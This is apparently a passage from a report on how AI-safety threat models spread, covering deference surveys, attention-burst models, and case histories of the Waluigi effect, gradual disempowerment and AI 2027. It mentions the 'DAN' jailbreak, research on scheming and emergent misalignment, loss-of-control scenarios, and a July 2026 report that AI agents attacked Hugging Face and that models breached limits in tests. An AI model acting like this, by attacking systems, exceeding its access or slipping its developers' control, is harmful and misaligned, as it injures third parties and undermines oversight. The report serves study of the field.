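None of these studies measured what happens when an influential AI safety researcher posts about a threat model. AK and Komatsuzaki post machine-learning papers of every kind, Branch and colleagues work in the life sciences, and Gauthier and colleagues asked about politics.

A map of who reposts whom in the debate about AI risk would help show how concentrated attention is and which accounts connect groups that otherwise ignore each other. It would be much weaker evidence of influence, because two researchers who post about the same threat model on the same day may both have read the same forum post. The map would also miss posts shared by copied link or private message, since neither leaves a public record. X's ranking formula gives these shares large weights because they show that someone cared enough to pass a post on.

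X's data could at best show when an account's followers heard of a threat model. To find out whether the account leads them to adopt it sooner, researchers would also have to survey the same followers repeatedly about their beliefs and work, while the account's owner chose at random which papers to post.

Until someone does this, the life scientists' trial gives the most useful guess. If its results carried over, a researcher with 20,000 followers who posted about a paper on a new threat model would roughly double the paper's traffic on X. A paper that would otherwise have had 25 citations after three years might get 28, or might get no extra citations. No comparable estimate exists for how many readers would accept the threat model or start working on it.

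The feed experiments suggest one way an influential account could affect belief over a longer period. Someone who follows an AI safety researcher after seeing an alarming post of hers will keep seeing her other posts long after that one has disappeared. If she later changes her mind about a threat model and says so, the people who learned of it from her have a good chance of finding out. A rebuttal from a critic they don't follow may never be considered for their feeds, and if it is, X cuts its score by a quarter.

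## What surveys and fieldwork show about deference

Deference means adopting a view because someone trusted holds it. For example, someone who follows an AI safety researcher on X may come to share her opinions without checking her reasons. Votes and reposts don't show whether people are deferring, so researchers have to survey people about whose opinions they rely on or study the community up close. Little such research exists, but nearly all of it is about AI safety.

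### A survey of whom people defer to

In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on "AI timelines", or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. These forecasts affect which threat models seem urgent. Ninety-one people answered, and *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports how often each name came up.

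The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Both came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, was further down.

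Clarke and McCaffary also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top.

Counting names overstates how varied the sources were. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report into one cluster because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments. One commenter suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to people in the main clusters.

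The popularity of "myself" is hard to interpret. Each person could give three answers, so someone who put themselves first and Cotra second counted towards both totals. Clarke advertised the survey in a post about deference, where anyone could respond, and people with their own views may have been more likely to take part. Another commenter thought respondents might not like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no independent view.

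The ranking is now dated. Clarke ran the survey about a month before ChatGPT launched, and Kokotajlo has since become much better known for leading the AI 2027 scenario. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on more recent expert interviews, held from March 2023 to February 2024, but the interviewer asked the experts to avoid deferring as far as they could. That is a good way to collect independent opinions, but it can't show whom the experts would otherwise have deferred to.

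### How ten opinions can come from two reports

Clarke ran the survey because he suspected that very few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), he worried that everything the community knew about the subject might come from the same ten or so people. People would then treat each other's forecasts as fresh evidence and become too confident, as they do when they misread an information cascade.

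A commenter on his post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to pass a certain milestone. They believed it because clever people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis and the people repeating his claim turned out to be right about a year later, but their agreement amounted to one piece of evidence.

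People can also rely on the same source without obviously deferring to it. In one of Clarke's examples, a person spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030. They could honestly say they had formed their own view, but their answer would still be wrong if the framework is wrong.

Suppose ten people each name the year in which they expect advanced AI. Five took their main assumptions from report A and five from report B, and each then adjusted the result after thinking about it. The reports have a typical error (a standard deviation) of ten years, the personal adjustments add a typical error of three years, and all of these errors are independent. If each person had started from a different report, the typical error of the group's average would be:

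√((10² + 3²) / 10) ≈ 3.3 years

With only two reports between them, it is:

√(10² / 2 + 3² / 10) ≈ 7.1 years

The personal errors mostly cancel out, but the errors in the reports don't, so the ten opinions are worth about as much as two independent ones. If eight people had used report A and only two had used report B, the typical error would be 8.3 years. A listener who knew about this split could reduce the error to 7.2 years by giving the two reports equal weight.

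The illusion is strongest when the reports happen to agree. The ten answers then differ by only about three years, so anyone who assumed they were independent would think their average was accurate to within about a year, when the typical error is still about seven years.

People disagree about where deference begins. Clarke thought that accepting an argument because you find it persuasive isn't deference, even if you heard it from somebody else. A commenter replied that people often think they are responding to technical reasons when they are really trusting the person who gave them. That person may also have left out the counterarguments or never heard them. Another commenter said they had found Yudkowsky's account of dangerous AI sensible when they read his essays in 2014 and 2015, but had mostly deferred to him because he seemed so much cleverer than they were.

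One remedy is for people to report their estimates from both before and after they defer to others. Suppose Ines's own analysis gives a 20% chance of advanced AI by a certain date and Tom's gives 40%. Ines respects Tom's judgement, so she settles on 30%. If she reports only that figure, a third person who averages it with Tom's will get 35%, which gives Tom's analysis three quarters of the weight. If Ines also reports the 20%, the third person can count each analysis once. The 30% may still be the best estimate for Ines to use in her own plans.

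This takes some discipline because, as one of Clarke's commenters pointed out, the two numbers tend to merge over time. Writing down the first number before talking to anyone would help, but few people with years in the field can remember what they thought before hearing from their colleagues.

Another commenter suggested measuring deference by asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's and then asking again. Researchers would compare the change with a simple rule that combines the two estimates by multiplying their odds. Under this rule, a person who starts at 60% (odds of 3 to 2) and sees an estimate of 75% (3 to 1) should move to about 82% (9 to 2). But the rule works only if the two people have separate evidence. If both estimates came from the same report, the second should hardly change the first, and researchers who ignored this would wrongly count people as stubborn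 for keeping close to their original estimate.

People can also go wrong by reacting against an expert. A commenter called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI. If people in AI safety don't take Marcus seriously, his doubts might even make them expect human-level AI sooner. The same commenter thought the community neglected whole subjects that could inform its forecasts, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

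### A study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how AI safety became a community with its own standards of knowledge in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in First Monday's 2024 special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

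In an interview on the Overthink podcast, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the work began in 2022, when she and her colleagues looked at who was receiving grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. For the paper, they examined four places where the community develops and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

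Ahmed said that people on the forums post research without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. A mistake in an early post could therefore spread to many later ones before anybody checks it. Forecasts and opinion surveys give journalists and officials figures to quote. Prizes draw in newcomers, but the organisers choose the question and the judges, so the winning entries may reflect the organisers' views more than ideas the entrants would have had on their own.

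Money can also hide a common source. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism, the movement behind the EA Forum.

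The main concern in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is uniform thinking. Navaie writes that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence but may also produce a "monoculture", and that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation.

That is plausible, but a description of four institutions can't show how uniform people's opinions are. Economists and physicists also have jargon, prizes and famous names, so the study would need a comparison with another field to show that AI safety is unusual. Ahmed is also an open critic of the community. The special issue's editors sought papers about power in AI, and its contributors reviewed one another's work, which is close to what people worry about in AI safety.

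### Inside and outside the field

Some people within AI safety share the concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* draws on interviews with academics and several AI safety researchers, who described a field in which colleagues, friends, partners and funders often live in the same few cities. This fits the co-authorship data. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Because the article criticises the circle around that funder, the conflict of interest makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

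The article's most concrete example is mechanistic interpretability, an attempt to work out how AI models compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of funders associated with them. But he considers the work misguided, so he was likely to look for an explanation other than merit. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more practical explanation, that students need supervisors and funders need people to fund. If they are right, a subject can attract a lot of work without many people changing their beliefs.

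Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The paper raises the concern that most claims to have found scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon. It compares this with the 1970s, when researchers read too much into apes' use of language. Researchers who expect to find something may over-interpret what they see, but they are also the people most likely to look for it, so the overlap is a reason to repeat the experiments rather than dismiss them.

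### When deference and separation make sense

Few people have time to check everything they need to know. A student choosing a summer project can't redo Cotra's report in an evening, and would probably do worse by trusting her own first guess than by deferring to the report. Clarke did not object to this kind of deference. He listed "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" as an example of clear communication, because a listener then knows not to count Cotra's opinion twice.

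Deference works best when some people have been right more often than others. Hassabis's prediction came true within about a year, so people could check it and decide how far to trust him next time. Nobody can yet check forecasts about AI several decades away, so people have to go by who seems cleverest or has put in the most work, and both are worse guides than a record of correct predictions.

The separate forums also protected ideas that universities rejected. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Most of the early researchers would have given up if they had deferred to machine learning experts. A community whose members think too much alike can therefore still add variety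 to science as a whole, much as sparse networks keep an unpopular method alive in Zollman's simulations.

That argument is weaker than it used to be. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual venues, and hostility from academics wasn't among them. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

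Speed is still a good reason to post on LessWrong instead of submitting to a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Overworked peer reviewers also sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT. Adam Gleave, the founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Moving from LessWrong to a conference would bring in new critics, but well-followed accounts would still influence a paper's reception.

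Navaie would let researchers share early ideas quickly but require more checking as the stakes rise. Under his proposed code, exploratory work needs little more than clearly labelled guesses, a list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. A claim that a method makes AI safer would need an independent team to repeat the work or try to break it. He suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

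In a pilot study, Navaie looked for signs of independent checking in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. If nobody else has tested a result, everyone who accepts it is deferring to one team. But Navaie coded all ten papers himself, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own findings, since replications usually come later. It would be fairer to search later literature for attempts to repeat each result, and to compare alignment papers with ordinary machine-learning papers, where Navaie acknowledges that independent replications are also uncommon.

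## Case histories of threat models that spread or faded

Most of the experiments and surveys described so far cover a few days or months, but a threat model can take years to catch on or fade. Following individual ideas from their first appearance covers that longer period, but makes it hard to separate the forum's effect from the effect of the news. A post about misbehaving chatbots that appears during a chatbot scandal would probably have found readers regardless of the forum's rules.

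### The shape of a burst of attention

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, proposed using the way attention rises and falls to distinguish interest caused by an outside event from interest spread by sharing. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the disaster of 26 December 2004 and then slowly declined. Searches for a Harry Potter film climbed well before its release, as people talked about it, and afterwards fell at about the same pace as they had risen.

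They tested the idea on eight months of view counts for nearly five million YouTube videos. In their model, the probability that someone waits a time t between hearing about a video and watching it is proportional to 1/t^(1+θ), so most waits are short but a few are very long. Each viewer also brings in μ others on average. Interest dies away soon after the event that caused it if μ is well below one, but takes much longer to decline if μ is close to one, because viewers keep bringing in others.

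Crane and Sornette estimated θ at about 0.4, which gives the three curves below. The percentages compare views on the tenth and thirtieth days after the peak with views on the first day.

| Cause of the burst | Do viewers pass it on? | Before the peak | Views fall as | Day 10 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event | Hardly | Little or no rise | 1/t^(1+θ) = 1/t^1.4 | 4% | 1% |
| Outside event | Yes | Little or no rise | 1/t^(1−θ) = 1/t^0.6 | 25% | 13% |
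| Sharing | Yes | Clear rise | 1/t^(1−2θ) = 1/t^0.2 | 63% | 51% |

About 90% of the videos had no burst that the test could use. Crane and Sornette sorted the other 500,000 or so by the share of views that came on the busiest day, and the most common exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The sorting partly guarantees this order, because a video that gets over 80% of its views in one day must have had a quick drop in views. Growth before the peak is a better check of the model. As the model predicts, videos with exponents near 0.2 had grown markedly before the peak, and the others had hardly grown at all.

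The test can suggest that an idea didn't build up by word of mouth, but it can't distinguish between a push from the platform and a push from the outside world. Crane and Sornette count it as an outside event when YouTube features a video, since the push doesn't come from viewers sharing it. The limitation is serious on a forum, where a LessWrong curation email or a new post's day or so on the front page could produce the same sudden jump as a news story.

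Small numbers also make it hard to measure how fast interest fades. If a post gets ten views a day, chance alone will typically move the count by about three in either direction. A large shock is visible even in a tiny series. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* describes downloads that ran at just under one a day until an interview appeared, then jumped to several tens a day. Inside and outside influences are also mixed together most of the time, as Roehner, Sornette and Andersen (2004) acknowledge in *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*.

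The dated evidence on AI safety ideas consists mostly of scattered scores, likes and links. These are much less informative than daily view counts, but they can still establish the order of events. For each idea below, the useful facts are when it first appeared, how it scored, whether moderators curated it, which newsletters covered it, how it spread on X, what work followed after one, three and twelve months, and what else was happening at the time. An idea may have spread because of amplification, because new evidence supported it, or because researchers could use it in their work.

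### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect is the idea that training a chatbot to be good makes it easier to bring out a character with the opposite traits. It is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. If the idea is right, a chatbot could be polite in every test and turn hostile as soon as a user found the right prompt.

The Waluigi effect appeared on X before it reached LessWrong. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* traces the name to 20 February 2023, when people were puzzling over the rudeness of Microsoft's new Bing Chat and over "DAN", a prompt that made ChatGPT ignore its rules. One of the first posts had 31 likes, and a couple of posts by another account passed 100 over the next two weeks or so. On 3 March, Cleo Nardo published a long explanation on LessWrong. Within three days, a post on X that included it had more than 1,000 likes.

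The idea seems to have spread slowly through sharing before the forum amplified it. But the posts came from different accounts, and Know Your Meme doesn't list their follower counts, so the jump may only reflect one account's larger audience.

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, started from the fact that a language model learns to continue text plausibly. In the novels and forum threads it learns from, a rule often appears shortly before somebody breaks it, and a character who keeps declaring his loyalty may turn out to be a rebel. Describing a character also takes much more information than then turning him into his opposite. Nardo argued that the model can switch from the loyal character to the rebel but not back. A secret rebel can be polite, so politeness never rules him out, but a single rebellious remark permanently rules out the loyal character. Long conversations should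 therefore end with the model playing the rebel.

Commenters found a flaw in the last step. Suppose the loyal character always outputs A, the rebel outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two characters are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the loyal character, so the chance of ever seeing a B is at most 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

Another commenter saved part of the argument by pointing out that a model can process only a limited stretch of text. If only ten outputs fit, the odds in favour of the loyal character never rise above 1,024 to one. Each new output then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, so a B will eventually appear. Nardo agreed but conceded that the switch to a rebel was not inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word.

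Nardo's evidence from Bing Chat had a different weakness. Nardo observed that the chatbot turned rude and never became polite again, but the examples came from a list of Bing behaving badly, which was unlikely to include many recoveries.

The post was still very popular. In *AI #3*, published six days after the post, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) ranked the Waluigi effect as the most important item of the week and wrote a shorter version for his readers. In a copy of LessWrong's rankings from April 2025, the post has 187 comments and 630 points, the second-highest score of any post from 2023. The copy doesn't show how quickly the votes arrived, where the voters came from, or when the post was curated, if it was.

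Links from later posts give a better idea of timing. The counts below come from the list under Nardo's post, with posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum counted once.

| Time since publication | New posts linking to it | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 8 | 8 |
| Months 2 and 3 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Months 4 to 12 | 18 | 2 |
| The next 28 months | 18 | 0.6 |

Interest fell steadily without disappearing. The 57 links are too few for a reliable comparison with Crane and Sornette's curves, and different periods point to different causes. Growth in total links between the first and third months implies an exponent of about 0.1, which suggests sharing, while growth between the third and twelfth months implies about 0.55, which suggests an outside event.

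A link also doesn't mean that anyone worked on the idea. One of the 57 linking posts is called "How to title your blog post or whatever". But another, published four weeks after Nardo's, reports early results from an experiment on whether language models continue false equations with more false equations. By September 2025, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, *Waluigi Effect* (Byrnes, 2023), listed only eight posts under that tag, including Nardo's.

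LessWrong's annual review is another sign that enthusiasm didn't last. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks a little over 200 posts, and Nardo's isn't among them, although the only 2023 post with more karma came nineteenth. A post needed at least one written review and a positive vote total to be ranked. The results don't show which of these Nardo's post lacked, so voters may have rejected it, or nobody may have reviewed it.

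Meanwhile, research on the characters that language models adopt was growing under other names. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) linked this behaviour to a "toxic persona", a pattern in the model's internal activity that the researchers could use to predict the behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, 2026) Proposed a general account in which the assistant is one of many characters that the underlying model can play.

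Only part of the Waluigi effect fits research on personas, and that research may not have drawn on it. Marks and colleagues claim no originality. They list several forerunners, including janus, who had discussed the Waluigi effect on X, but they don't list Nardo. Nardo's post also built on the earlier theory that language models simulate characters, so both accounts may have come from that theory rather than one from the other.

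Nardo's distinctive claim was that training a model to be good makes the bad character easier to elicit. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, comes from training on bad examples. Wang and colleagues found it even in models without safety training, so it doesn't depend on an earlier effort to make the model good. They also restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, so the model isn't permanently stuck in the bad character, at least when developers can retrain it.

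The closest follow-up to Nardo's claim came two and a half years after the post. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treated a language model as a combination of characters, each with its own probabilities for the next word. They proved that, under their assumptions, bringing out a benevolent character also brings out an antagonistic one. In their analysis, bringing out the antagonistic character and then suppressing it worked better than only reinforcing the benevolent one. These results are mathematical, so they can't show how often real chatbots switch to an antagonistic character.

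Researchers disagree about the newer work. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, deny that the effect is a change of persona. They found that a model behaved worse on questions that more closely resembled its harmful training data. Across 12 settings, the correlation between distance from that data and "evilness" averaged −0.73.

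The Waluigi effect most likely took off when it did because Bing Chat had just behaved strangely, giving people new evidence to explain. Amplification may explain much of how far the idea spread. It had a memorable name, a popular newsletter covered it, and people joked about it on X, where one joke got over 800 likes in two days. But a high score doesn't establish a cascade, and the detailed objections in the post's comments show that at least some readers were judging the argument for themselves.

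Persona research may have lasted longer because it was more useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* presents personas as an especially tractable way to influence how models behave in new situations. Researchers can train a model on a chosen set of examples and measure the change. It is harder to test whether a model's good behaviour hides a bad character, since researchers who fail to bring it out might just not have found the right prompt.

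Nardo's critics partly refuted the strongest version of the Waluigi effect, and newer work replaced the name. The broader idea that chatbots play characters survived, but it predates Nardo's post.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without the sudden betrayal found in most stories about AI taking over. It argues that governments and companies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. As AI replaces human work and thinking, people's influence over these institutions could weaken until they can no longer recover it.

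For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, the government would have less reason to do so, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues put the paper online on 28 January 2025. Kulveit's EA Forum post about it went up two days later and had 36 points on 7 February. By 4 February, the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) had released a recording of the paper's summary. The podcast covers every LessWrong post that is curated or has at least 125 karma, so the paper's LessWrong post had probably met one of those conditions within a week. It isn't clear whether moderators or voters first promoted it.

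Matthew Barnett objected on the EA Forum the same day. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. He disputed whether the outcome would be bad, but not the prediction itself. Someone who agreed with him could therefore find the threat model likely and still see no reason to work on preventing it.

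About six months after publication, the idea passed peer review, which few forum posts go through. Kulveit and colleagues published a version as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Acceptance suggests that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but not that they believed it. It also gave researchers who don't read LessWrong a conference paper to cite.

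The idea wasn't entirely new. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later EA Forum post, presents the paper as further support for Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like", in which humanity loses control "with a whimper". The essay had been a favourite in LessWrong's 2019 review, so many readers already knew a similar argument. Part of the paper's success may have come from reviving that argument under a clearer name. Counting only uses of the new name would date the idea to 2025 and exaggerate how fast it spread.

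The paper seems to have spread more because it was useful to other fields than because it offered new evidence. It breaks the danger down into the economy, culture and the state, so economists and political scientists can each study a part of it without knowing how to train a language model. New evidence doesn't seem to have played much part, because the paper analyzes how institutions work and doesn't report an experiment or respond to a particular accident. Amplification may also have helped, since the people who wrote it already had readers on LessWrong and announced it on X.

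A firmer judgement isn't possible because the record lacks dated like counts from X, dated newsletter coverage, and comparable counts of follow-up work after one, three and twelve months. The conference paper at least shows that the idea outlasted its first week on the front page. But the people who proposed the idea also wrote the paper, so it is weak evidence that anyone else had taken up the work.

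### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years and risk losing control of the systems they build. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on a dedicated website in April 2025. The LessWrong post contained only the first half of the story, and Kokotajlo's introduction urged people to read the website instead, so even a complete record of the post's karma would not reflect much of the audience.

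The launch of AI 2027 relied more on several broadcasts than on a gradual build-up. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, announced it to his newsletter's readers in *Introducing AI 2027*. Mowshowitz also covered it in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. About six weeks after publication, *The New York Times* ran a long interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video summary and later played its audio in a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

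These mentions weren't all independent, since Alexander had helped write the scenario, though Mowshowitz and Douthat had no role in producing it. Many of Douthat's readers had never heard of the forum. Dated view counts and X likes would help show which mentions mattered most, but this record lacks them.

As a reason to take the scenario seriously, Alexander cited Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years, "What 2026 Looks Like", which turned out to be unusually accurate. He also listed some of its errors. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had also predicted that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022.

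Mowshowitz was also impressed by this record. However, Alexander was promoting his own project when he assessed the record. Being right about the next few years of chatbots is also weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, since nobody has experienced one.

The scenario is also useful to researchers because it predicts a sequence of events with dates, which a general warning about automated research does not. Readers can compare each stage with what has happened and work out which assumption failed.

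*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that people broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, whatever the intent. If so, the attention its vivid story drew may have spread the belief that a race to build advanced AI is unavoidable, which its authors didn't want to encourage.

The title "AI 2027" made the forecast look firmer than it was. Alexander's subtitle for the announcement was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and at the end of 2025 the group published a new model that put fully automated coding several years later than the scenario does. The revision weakens the case for urgency but doesn't refute the threat model, because a company could lose control of automated research in 2032 in much the same way as in 2027.

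A survey of the same readers before and after the revision would have been a good way to study how people abandon ideas. It could have distinguished readers who had accepted the argument about automated research from those who had mainly been impressed by the approaching deadline, or by how many others were talking about it. The first group should have changed their predicted dates and kept most of their concern, while the second had less reason to stay concerned.

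Amplification explains the scenario's initial burst of attention better than it explains the attention to gradual disempowerment, because the scenario's authors and people close to them ran several of the channels. But the reach of those channels can't explain on its own why a newspaper columnist and an unaffiliated newsletter writer also thought the scenario was worth covering. Kokotajlo's forecasting record and the story's detail are plausible reasons.

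### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

Attention to AI agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026 had a much clearer starting point. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its models, in tests dating back to April. On 26 August, *Fortune* covered further reports about the Hugging Face attack.

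The public could react to these incidents only after the companies disclosed them. Outsiders could not discuss Anthropic's April tests as a known incident until the end of July, so flat attention before then would not mean that nothing had happened. The companies therefore set the timing of public attention by choosing when to publish, as a forum's moderators do when they send a curation email.

New evidence is the obvious explanation for the first burst of attention, and neither karma nor an influential account could have created the attack. Amplification may still have affected who heard about it and how long they kept discussing it. The timing of the disclosures can't establish whether the reports were useful to researchers, which would show in the work they later did with them.

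Based on Crane and Sornette's curves, attention two weeks after a single burst should be at about 3% of its first-day level if hardly anyone passes the story on, and about 21% if many people do. A researcher could look for this difference in daily counts of searches or new posts between 16 and 29 July, but would have to allow for any jump when the public learned of OpenAI's role. From 30 July, the counts would also include people drawn by Anthropic's disclosure, so a slow decline could be two separate bursts added together.
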